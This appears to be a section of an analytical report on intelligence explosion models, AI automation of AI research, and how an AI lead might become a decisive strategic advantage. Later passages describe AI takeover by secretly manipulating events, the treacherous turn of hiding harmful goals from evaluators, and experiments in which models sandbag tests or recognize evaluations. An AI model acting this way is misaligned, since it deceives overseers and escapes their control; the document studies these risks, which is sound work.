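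The paper begins with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software becomes efficient enough to run two researchers on the same computers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite after 8 months. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

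Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. An explosion requires r to be above 1. For computer vision, the research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Forethought then adjusts for improvements that these figures leave out, such as new capabilities, and its best guess is that r is about 1 to 4.

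These estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. Some of the progress may have depended on running larger experiments, and some of the best ideas may have worked only at a new scale. For the case where hardware is fixed, Forethought lowers its estimate to about 0.5 to 2, a range that includes the critical value.

The number r can be converted into Bostrom's terms. If the system does all the research and contributes effort equal to its intelligence, recalcitrance is proportional to I raised to the power 1/r − 1. With r = 1, recalcitrance is constant. With r = 0.5, it equals I, as in the slow case of the worked example. With r = 2, it falls as one over the square root of I, and the system in the example would go from crossover to I = 100 in less than four months. Forethought's range for r therefore includes both the 73-year and the four-month outcomes. Bostrom's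 explosive case, where recalcitrance falls as 1/I, would require an infinite r, which is beyond any of these estimates.

Software could improve substantially even in a fizzle. If software took one month to double when AI first automated the research, and r were 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last. Software would improve roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Forethought very roughly compares to the current yearly progress of the leading AI systems from software and hardware combined.

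Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too, because an algorithm can only run as fast as its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous, the whole would be only ten times faster. In AI development, the bottlenecks could be the computing power that experiments need and the months that companies spend training their largest models. Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for experiments and shortens training runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train it. That is reasonable evidence that small experiments can replace some large ones, though it is hard to say how many.

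### Generation time

The length of a training run matters more in reality than in these models. In an equation like Bostrom's, improvement is continuous, so a system benefits from each gain immediately. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new model before anyone can use it for research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and he shows that it determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

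If the generation time is fixed, or shrinks but never falls below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. Only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Some rules, such as growth proportional to the square of capability, reach infinity in a finite time in a continuous model, but applied in steps they give very fast growth without a vertical asymptote.

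Capability can reach infinity only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many. In a process like this, capability can reach infinity even if each generation improves by less than the one before, provided that the total improvement has no limit.

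No one expects a real system to become infinitely capable, so Ord's result is useful because it shows where a model must break down. In Bostrom's box, intelligence keeps multiplying during the final hours before the 18-month mark, so designing and training a new system would have to take minutes and then seconds. Some improvement loops are already that short, such as an AI rewriting the instructions it works from, but Ord thinks these would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Designing a better training method takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades.

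Ord thinks it plausible that AI research will go through several phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues at a faster exponential rate until the technology approaches its limits. People could easily lose control during the acceleration or the fast exponential phase. Ord also points out that even if the shape of the curve didn't change, making progress ten times faster would fit a decade of human-speed research into each year.

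Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on how returns and generation times behave over the whole future course of the process. A value of r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but r could fall next year. He suggests that governments might require the leading developers to report their generation times.

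### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published some direct evidence of AI's part in AI research, in an index of how much of the company's research and development its Claude models carry out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the levels that matter most at present. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

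Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it had reached AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the automation levels. Anthropic's models were therefore rating their own contribution. The result may still be accurate, but an outside group would need to check a sample of the ratings before anyone relied on the exact figure.

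The index measures the share of work above a cutoff, so it can jump when ability improves only a little. If the pass mark is 60 and most of a class scores 58, three extra marks each will move most of the class from failing to passing. The index may have risen quickly because much of Anthropic's work was just below AL4 in the spring.

### Work done and improvement caused

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes the index as the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and AI's effect on speed could be much smaller than 26% suggests or, in some circumstances, larger.

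Suppose that Claude's 26% of the work used to take up 26% of the researchers' time and now takes no time at all. Research would then take 74% as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to make half of the work instantaneous. In practice, Claude's part does take time and people have to supervise it, which reduces the speedup. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human reviewers became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

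A count of tasks can also mislead because tasks differ in value. Claude might write hundreds of routine test scripts while a person has the one idea that makes the next model better. Or Claude might find a better training method in an afternoon, in which case a very small share of the work would have caused most of the improvement. And when AI makes small jobs easy, people ask for many they would have skipped before. Including these in the sample could raise Claude's share even though they replace no human work.

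A deeper problem with Bostrom's definition is that it adds the system's effort to everyone else's as if either could replace the other. If two people carry a piano upstairs and neither could do it alone, it makes no sense to ask which of them contributed more than half. Similarly, if Claude writes code that nobody could write in the time available, and human reviewers catch mistakes that would otherwise ruin the model, progress might nearly stop if either were removed, so each would seem to drive most of the improvement. The crossover point is definite only to the extent that AI can do the work without people, and AL4 by definition still has a person supervising.

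Tests of individual models are not enough to show whether AI is driving its own improvement. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research from its code and data, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the extent of automation separately from its effects on progress and oversight. One of their measures is the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also ask whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, which a single figure for AI's share of research would not show.

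One direct approach would be to have similar teams work with and without AI for several months and compare their progress. This would be expensive for a company racing its competitors, and the result would soon be out of date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic plans to keep publishing its measurements and, according to Raj, to let independent evaluators monitor the main ones.

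## How a lead in AI could become decisive

To gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) from fast growth, one project has to get well ahead of the rest and stay there long enough to use its lead. Fast growth alone is not enough, since everyone might grow fast together. In his fifth chapter, Bostrom argues that whether a project gets such a lead depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and its followers.

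### The lead and the length of the takeoff

According to Grace's summary of the chapter, the leading project in the historical cases Bostrom considers was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If a takeoff lasts a week, a project with a three-month lead will finish before its closest rival begins. If it lasts thirty years, a three-month lead hardly matters, and many projects will go through the takeoff at the same time. If it lasts a year or two, either outcome is possible.

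Even a follower that begins its own takeoff before the leader finishes may end up far behind. Suppose both projects improve along the same path, doubling in capability every d months, and the follower is g months behind. The leader is then more capable by a factor of

$$2^{g/d}$$

A developer with a six-month lead over a rival is only 1.19 times as capable if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

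The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's keeps growing if progress accelerates. In Solomonoff's example, capability takes two years to double, then one year, then six months, and so on, so it would become infinite after four years. A follower six months behind on this path begins with 89% of the leader's capability. By month 42 it has half, and by month 47 only a seventh, although it is still six months behind. Bostrom expects machine intelligence to rise exponentially after crossover, which he thinks makes the leader more likely to get a DSA "even if the takeoff is not fast".

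### What widens or closes the gap

These figures leave out anything the follower learns from the leader, but ideas spread through published research, imitation, theft and employees who change jobs. Bostrom thinks a leading AI project might lose its secrets more slowly than other organizations, because AI could help it solve problems of loyalty. He also thinks a rival who closely monitored the leader would still need months to switch to the leader's approach. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, one participant asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers.

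Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is a serious possibility for current AI companies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a scale of five security levels, on which a developer at the highest level can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. The paper reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A state could therefore steal their models. A competitor can also recover part of the lead without theft through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the leader's model. But a thief gets only the version that existed on the day of the theft. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every month and the thief cannot improve the stolen copy, the leader's model will be eight times as capable as the copy after three months.

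The leader may also give up its advantage by selling the technology. Paul Christiano, in a guest section of Grace's post, observes that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it is more useful on a larger scale. Grace gives the example of writing, which speeds up learning so much that its inventor might have thought it a good way to seize power alone, but would probably have done better to share it.

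Mergers can narrow or widen the leader's advantage. If the second and third projects pool their work, they may catch up with the leader, but if the leader absorbs the second project, its closest rival is the project that had been third. Christiano expects that even in wartime, when selling technology might help an enemy, coalitions would share it until at most a handful of factions remained.

Governments could also narrow or widen the gap. A government that taxed away the leader's profits or regulated its research would tend to narrow it. If a government instead took over the leading project and gave it more money and better security, the gap might widen, and the government would hold any resulting DSA. Bostrom expects large powers to want to monitor or control such projects if they anticipate an intelligence explosion. But they might not anticipate one, and a small project designed to be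 secret from the start would be hard to find.

### Outproducing the world

Christiano is sceptical that a small group could get a DSA. Even with better technology, he argues, such a group will usually do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, which is much larger. He estimated in 2014 that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion organization, which he noted is still a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

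He considered a jump of this size conceivable but unlikely. Grace quotes a similar opinion from Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher for nine years and never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. Hanson thought that getting many details right mattered more in most big systems.

Leading AI companies now have budgets in the tens of billions of dollars, which changes the calculation considerably. The table uses a round figure of $50 billion a year for a company's budget and $100 trillion for world output.

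| Annual budget | Gain needed to match $1 trillion | Gain needed to match $10 trillion | Gain needed to match the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
| $50 billion | 20-fold | 200-fold | 2,000-fold |

A company with $50 billion needs a 200-fold productivity gain to reach the level that Christiano's team would reach with a 10,000-fold gain. That takes between seven and eight doublings instead of thirteen. A 1,000-fold gain would now make the company equivalent to half the world economy. But its rivals have grown too, and if they make the same gains from similar AI, the company gets no closer to a DSA.

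In these comparisons, a dollar of output also counts as equally useful for every purpose. An AI company might become 200 times as productive at writing software and no better at making chips or missiles. But it might not need to match the whole economy. A participant in the reading group pointed out that overcoming the armies of the northern hemisphere could be enough, and that an AI able to steal faster than the world economy grows could gain power without producing much. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to steal the world's resources without serious consequences.

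The arithmetic could fail more completely if the relative value of different resources changed suddenly. Christiano described a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90%, perhaps because the ability to do AI research has become worth more than almost everything else. He thought this unlikely, particularly if people saw the change coming.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

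A project may not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world to get a DSA. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) assumes for the sake of argument that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a slogan he attributes to Christiano. He argues that even then there is at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI will be able to get a DSA.

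Kokotajlo compares countries across time using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had an advantage at least that large over the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was decisive then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be decisive when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster.

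To explain how a project could get so far ahead, he describes a model in which every project publishes some of its discoveries and keeps the rest secret. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year, nine rivals make 10 each, and every project publishes half. After a year the leader can use its own 12 discoveries and the 45 its rivals published, for a total of 57, while each rival can use 56. The leader's advantage grows by one discovery a year, even though the rivals together make 7.5 times as many discoveries. It would grow much faster if having more discoveries made a project better at finding new ones.

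With the same numbers, the leader is vulnerable to a coalition. If the nine rivals shared everything and stopped publishing, they would have 96 discoveries and the leader would have only its own 12. Kokotajlo answers that AI research depends on rare, talented people talking face to face, so coalitions would find it harder to share research than to restrict trade. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a DSA, which is true, though a DSA held jointly by most of the world's governments is a rather different danger from one held by a single company.

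He also expects secrets to last long enough. Spying and leaks would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did, and the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb despite having spies in the Manhattan Project. Investors would not necessarily force a project to sell its technology early either, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

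The weakest part of the argument is the conversion of a short lead in AI into a longer historical one. In Kokotajlo's illustrative scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he says is like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. By his own rule it should be 5 to 50 years, and it reaches 30 only if progress is at least 60 times faster. The conversion also requires factories to speed up as much as research. A country with plans for a superior warship gains nothing until it builds the ships, and with a lead of 0.3 years it has less than four months to do so.

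Kokotajlo called the post an argument by analogy and, at best, one argument among many. After comments from Christiano and others, he added a note that he intended to write a significantly improved version within two weeks. He ended by saying he was not very confident in the argument, and he claimed only that one project might still take over even if progress is gradual.

### A fixed level or a distance from rivals

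In Kokotajlo's comparison, power depends on how far apart competitors are. He suggests that any great power of 1910 could have conquered most of the world if the others had not been there to resist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about AI. They say a DSA may require a large lead, such as having AI at level 30 while competitors are at level 15. They think people who want their country to race for AGI tend to imagine instead that a fixed level of capability gives a DSA over anyone at a lower level, even the level just below.

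Evaluators could test for a fixed level of AI capability as they would for any other capability milestone. But if a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) depends on the size of the lead over competitors, AI at level 30 might give its owner a DSA one year and not the next, because competitors had since reached level 28.

Defence may also need less capability than conquest. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that a rival only has to develop something that can block the leader, which usually takes less time than developing the means to dominate everyone.

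Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a decisive lead will be easy to achieve. Military strength may depend mainly on the number of weapons, and robotics has progressed so slowly that it is not obvious AI can manufacture them quickly. Staying ahead is also harder than catching up if increases in computing power bring diminishing returns.

An intelligence explosion might still give one state a large lead. One reply is that a state has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) only if it stays in control of its AI, and an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for a government not to rely on winning the race, but it is much less reassuring about the danger of an AI takeover, because an AI that escaped control could have the DSA itself.

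### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what would have to be true for a state to get such an advantage by developing superintelligence first.

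Some researchers conclude that a lead in AI would be decisive only if military capability improved extremely rapidly or in a sudden leap. If it improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or use force to stop the leading project before it finished. A superintelligence would also have to undermine its opponents' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. The United States, for instance, might win an all-out war with China, but would not accept the loss of a major city to do so.

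Preventing nuclear retaliation would be very difficult. Suppose an opponent has 100 nuclear warheads, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is only 37%. To raise it to 90%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, and it could not rehearse the attack. In practice, the chances are not independent, because one submarine can carry many warheads, and failing to detect it could make the attack fail.

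The condition applies most clearly to a state that attacks openly. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between groups of humans, with an AI secretly manipulating events or advising one side. Nuclear weapons would not deter an AI that nobody recognized as the attacker. The AI would still have to deal with those weapons eventually, but it might do so by gaining influence over the people who control them.

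Katzke and Futerman argue that states afraid of losing their nuclear deterrent could attack a rival's data centres or chip factories before the rival completed a superintelligence. A smaller lead that other states don't notice may therefore be more useful than a large, visible one.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

The arguments so far mostly leave open whether a lead will grow or shrink. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models this for two economies. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful length of time.

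The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in computer hardware. If hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, the equations for quality and use are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \lambda_z z + \rho x$$

Here x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower imitates the leader. The number β measures how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. When both λs are negative, the gaps grow if

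$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are each 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the leader's advantage fades. If β and ρ are each 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the advantage grows, even though AI does not directly improve itself. A hardware shortage can interrupt this process, but it can also protect the leader if the leader's higher income lets it buy more hardware than the follower.

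Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of three months to two years. In about 20% of the runs, the follower's position was stable enough for the gap to close. In about half, the leader's income became 100 times the follower's within twenty years. Of that half, 96% involved an intelligence explosion, which in the model means a positive λₓ, so that a lead in quality produces a larger one. Nearly all of the other 4% came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

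These percentages are not estimates of how likely each outcome is. Sytsma drew λₓ uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the beginning. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The share of runs that produce extreme dominance therefore depends heavily on how many of them assume that a lead in AI quality feeds itself.

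When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, but barely changed how many runs converged. In this model, the feedback determines whether the leader becomes dominant, and a longer head start makes that happen sooner.

Sytsma cautions that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce anyone. The model leaves out alliances and war and assumes that people keep control of their AI. A country 100 times richer than a nuclear-armed rival could still be unable to conquer it.

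### How large leads are now

Current leads in AI look small. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best models overall. The median time at the top of Epoch's capabilities index is about seven weeks. Under Kokotajlo's conversion, a four-month lead would be equivalent to a lead of 3 to 33 years during the Industrial Revolution, but only if it stayed at four months while progress became 10 to 100 times faster.

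Gaps between released models may be quite different from gaps in power. A developer could keep its best model for internal use, and its real lead might then be much longer than outsiders know. A follower could do the same. A model distilled from the leader's might also match it on familiar tests but do worse on new problems.

The number of copies matters as well. A company with enough computers to run a million copies of its model is more powerful than one that can run ten thousand copies of an equally good model. But copies add to a company's power only if they act on its behalf. A company that sold its AI widely could be very rich without being able to direct what its customers' copies do.

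### Crossover with and without decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) depends on a project's position relative to its rivals, while crossover depends on who does the research, so an AI project can reach either without the other. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | No DSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| **Before crossover** | A company's AI does a quarter of its research, and rivals have models of similar ability | A government's AI can defeat every nuclear deterrent but does no AI research |
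| **After crossover** | Three companies' AIs do most of the work of improving themselves and stay a few weeks apart | One project's AI rapidly improves itself and is months ahead of an unprepared world |

Anthropic probably belonged in the top left in August 2026, when Claude led 26% of the company's research and development and competitors were close behind or ahead. Bostrom worries most about the bottom right, where self-improvement turns a modest lead into an enormous one before anyone can respond.

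A long time could pass after crossover without anyone gaining a DSA. If three companies passed crossover within weeks of each other and kept learning from one another's products, each might improve a hundredfold without gaining much on the other two. The balance could end if one of them found a way to improve much faster or if their AIs began to cooperate. A company that passed crossover alone could also fail to gain a DSA if further improvements became so difficult that the rest of the world had years to catch up.

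An AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage without crossover or any self-improvement. Human researchers might build an AI that tracks every missile submarine and guides interceptors accurately enough to stop almost any warhead. If only one government had it, along with the weapons to exploit it, that government might be able to dominate the world. Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research would give no warning of this, because people could have done all the research themselves.

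## Why decisive advantage is hard to recognize before it is used

The main objection to using decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a danger threshold is that nobody would know when an actor had reached it. Critics have mostly raised this problem about superintelligence and rivalry between states. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls it "threshold observability". Within weeks of the Soviet Union's secret first nuclear test, British and American aircraft had collected radioactive samples from it. The article predicts no equivalent for superintelligence and questions whether either side's intelligence services could "fully gauge when the threshold moment has arrived". It adds that decisive leads in the contest between hiding nuclear weapons and finding them may be "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time". MIRI's *Refining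 MAIM* similarly says that a plan for states to sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects suffers from "unclear and unmonitorable red lines".

The objection can mean that people could never be certain in advance that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage, that they could not estimate how likely it is, or that they could never rule it out for a particular system. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first can be true when the other two are false. For example, a doctor cannot be certain that a patient will have a heart attack this year, but she can estimate the chance from his age and blood pressure, and she can practically rule it out for a healthy twenty-year-old.

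### Success as the only proof

Since a DSA is the power to dominate the world, it may seem that an actor can only prove it has one by dominating the world. By then, the threshold would be useless as a warning. This argument is reconstructed from the definition rather than taken from a particular critic.

The outcome of a takeover attempt would not prove whether an actor had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A winner might have been lucky, and an actor with a 90% chance of taking over would still fail one time in ten. But a DSA is a disposition, and people often learn about dispositions without triggering them. Engineers, for example, decide how heavy a lorry a bridge can carry without loading it until it collapses. They test samples of the steel, calculate how the beams share the weight, and drive lighter lorries across to see how far the bridge bends.

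The comparison is imperfect because engineers have a long record of steel and bridges that broke, and nobody has a record of attempted AI takeovers. People therefore have to estimate the chance of a successful takeover from its separate steps, some of which they can test, and the estimate will be imprecise. If there were three steps, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success, the overall chance could be anywhere from 12.5% to 73%, and even the low end would justify precautions.

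pimpale proposes to judge possible routes to a DSA in this way before anyone has used them. The questions for each route include how close the technology is, who could get hold of it, how long they would need to control a powerful AI, and what countermeasures exist. Another is what materials the route requires. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a cyberweapon needs only a computer, so people are less likely to notice someone preparing a cyberattack.

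pimpale also expects superintelligent AI to develop technologies that people already foresee before it gets to any that nobody has thought of, because the foreseeable ones are easier. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, about thirty years before anyone built one. This is only one favourable example, and pimpale's own list of routes ends with "unknown unknowns".

### An attack nobody can rehearse

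Even an actor with a DSA may want to be nearly certain of it before attacking. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a state could hardly ever be that certain of its advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent. To escape retaliation, it would have to destroy all the opponent's nuclear weapons, cut the communications that leaders use to order a launch, or intercept whatever missiles survived.

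Lalwani points out that "these are not capabilities that can be tested in advance". She imagines someone telling the American president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to wonder whether decoys had fooled the system, and could find out for sure only by launching an attack.

Winter-Levy makes the same argument about malware. An attacker cannot test it on the real command network because the test might look like the start of a nuclear strike. The attacker can practise on a model of the network, but the model will only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the best-protected systems in the world. Breaking into the real network early would provide better information but give the defenders more time to notice. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister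 that may order a nuclear response if the commander concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, writes in her summary that the lack of testing "makes confidence nearly impossible". That is probably too strong, because a state can test many parts of the attack separately. Its navy can practise following a rival's submarines in peacetime, since doing so is not an act of war. The state can also fire interceptors at its own missiles and decoys. But it cannot find out whether all the parts would work at once against an enemy that uses tricks held in reserve.

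One can also estimate the prospects of such an attack years ahead. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) lists six requirements for a disarming strike, such as locating every submarine and destroying every missile silo, and argues that cost, not physics, has kept them out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building interceptors will run out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the enemy had no such AI, the enemy would run out first. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s.

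Other people can check an estimate like this against public figures. In the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale cites, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and both are mostly intellectual work. If AI did all this work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall by a factor of ten, AI would also have to make manufacturing and components much cheaper. Pimpale expects large savings there too, but this part of the forecast is less certain.

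Winter-Levy observes that rivals would see a state filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, and have time to respond. But a state could also use AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects. Its chances might then improve greatly with no outward sign, and it would know far more about its advantage than anyone else.

Being unable to rehearse an attack is mainly a reason for cautious governments to hold back. An AI willing to attack with a low chance of success would not need a rehearsal.

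### Rivals who change and keep secrets

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also argues that the gap between rivals is what counts. If so, observers have to follow both sides, and both have reason to hide what they are doing.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines this difficulty in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the sabotage plan that MIRI criticized. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable any project that came too close. A state would have to notice the project in time, chiefly by watching for chips, computing power and data centres. But a better algorithm could matter just as much and would be much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model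 it developed for considerably less than leading American models cost. Research spread across many laboratories is even harder to follow, and spying on it could itself provoke a conflict.

A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's lead. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly and attack needlessly. If Chinese researchers invented a powerful new model design and American spies missed it, the United States might not act until it was too late. Secrets kept by the leader make people underestimate the danger, while secrets kept by the defenders, such as a hidden reserve of missiles, make them overestimate it. Overestimating a rival state's lead could start a war, whereas overestimating an AI's chances of taking over mostly wastes effort.

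These difficulties make any estimate uncertain and soon out of date, but it is still possible to make one. Military planners assess the balance of forces under the same conditions, and they repeat the assessment because the balance changes. Defenders also have an advantage over outside observers because they can inspect their own systems. A power company can use AI to attack its own network and then repair the weaknesses it finds. Each repair makes a takeover a little less likely, even if nobody knows exactly how likely it was before.

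States may be able to deter one another without agreeing on exactly where the threshold lies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of MAIM that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they perceived as an imminent threat to their survival. The accuracy of those perceptions would still matter a great deal.

### The treacherous turn

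An AI may also mislead the people assessing it by behaving well until it is strong enough to act against them, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, introduces the idea with a story. Driverless trucks and military drones cause occasional accidents through poor judgement. Engineers make them smarter, the accidents become rarer, and people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a closed environment. Its behavior improves as its intelligence increases, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

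The lesson about trucks and drones was correct because those machines did harm by mistake, but it does not apply to an AI that has harmful goals and understands its situation. Such an AI has good reason to cooperate until nobody can stop it, so the researchers would see good behavior from a harmful AI as well as from a harmless one.

More tests would not help if a deceptive AI would pass them too. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of being harmless, a 10% chance of being harmful in a way that tests reveal, and a 10% chance of being harmful and hiding it. Passing every test rules out only the second possibility, which raises the chance that the AI is harmless to 80/90, or about 89%. After a thousand more such tests, the chance would still be 89%.

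A test can miss a treacherous turn because the AI has not yet planned it. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is not yet strong enough to overcome resistance, it may then keep the idea to itself. An examination the week before it had the idea would have found no secret plan. Bostrom also describes an AI that does not mind if its programmers shut it down, because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that they trust the successor more.

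In these stories, the AI hides its intentions. It might conceal a harmful goal perfectly while everyone could still see that it had become strong enough to take over, as long as they didn't treat its good behavior as a sign of weakness. To hide a decisive strategic advantage, the AI would have to hide its abilities too.

### Models that recognize tests or underperform in them

Current AI models can sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of ability, when researchers give them a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, describes one such experiment. Researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under control instructions. This shows that the model could follow the instruction,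 but not that it would choose to sandbag on its own.

In the other experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if more than 50% of its answers were correct. The model performed worse than it did without this condition, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is stronger evidence because nobody had told the model to fail, but the researchers had still supplied both the goal and the reason to hide its ability.

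There is also a theoretical reason to expect AI systems to sandbag without being instructed to. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) presents a mathematical model of safety evaluation in which perfectly rational agents underperform because that is their best strategy. The model does not show how often real systems sandbag.

To deliberately underperform only on tests, a model has to recognize when it is being tested. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested during an information retrieval exercise. A later study found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognize alignment tests from their transcripts and often identified their exact purpose.

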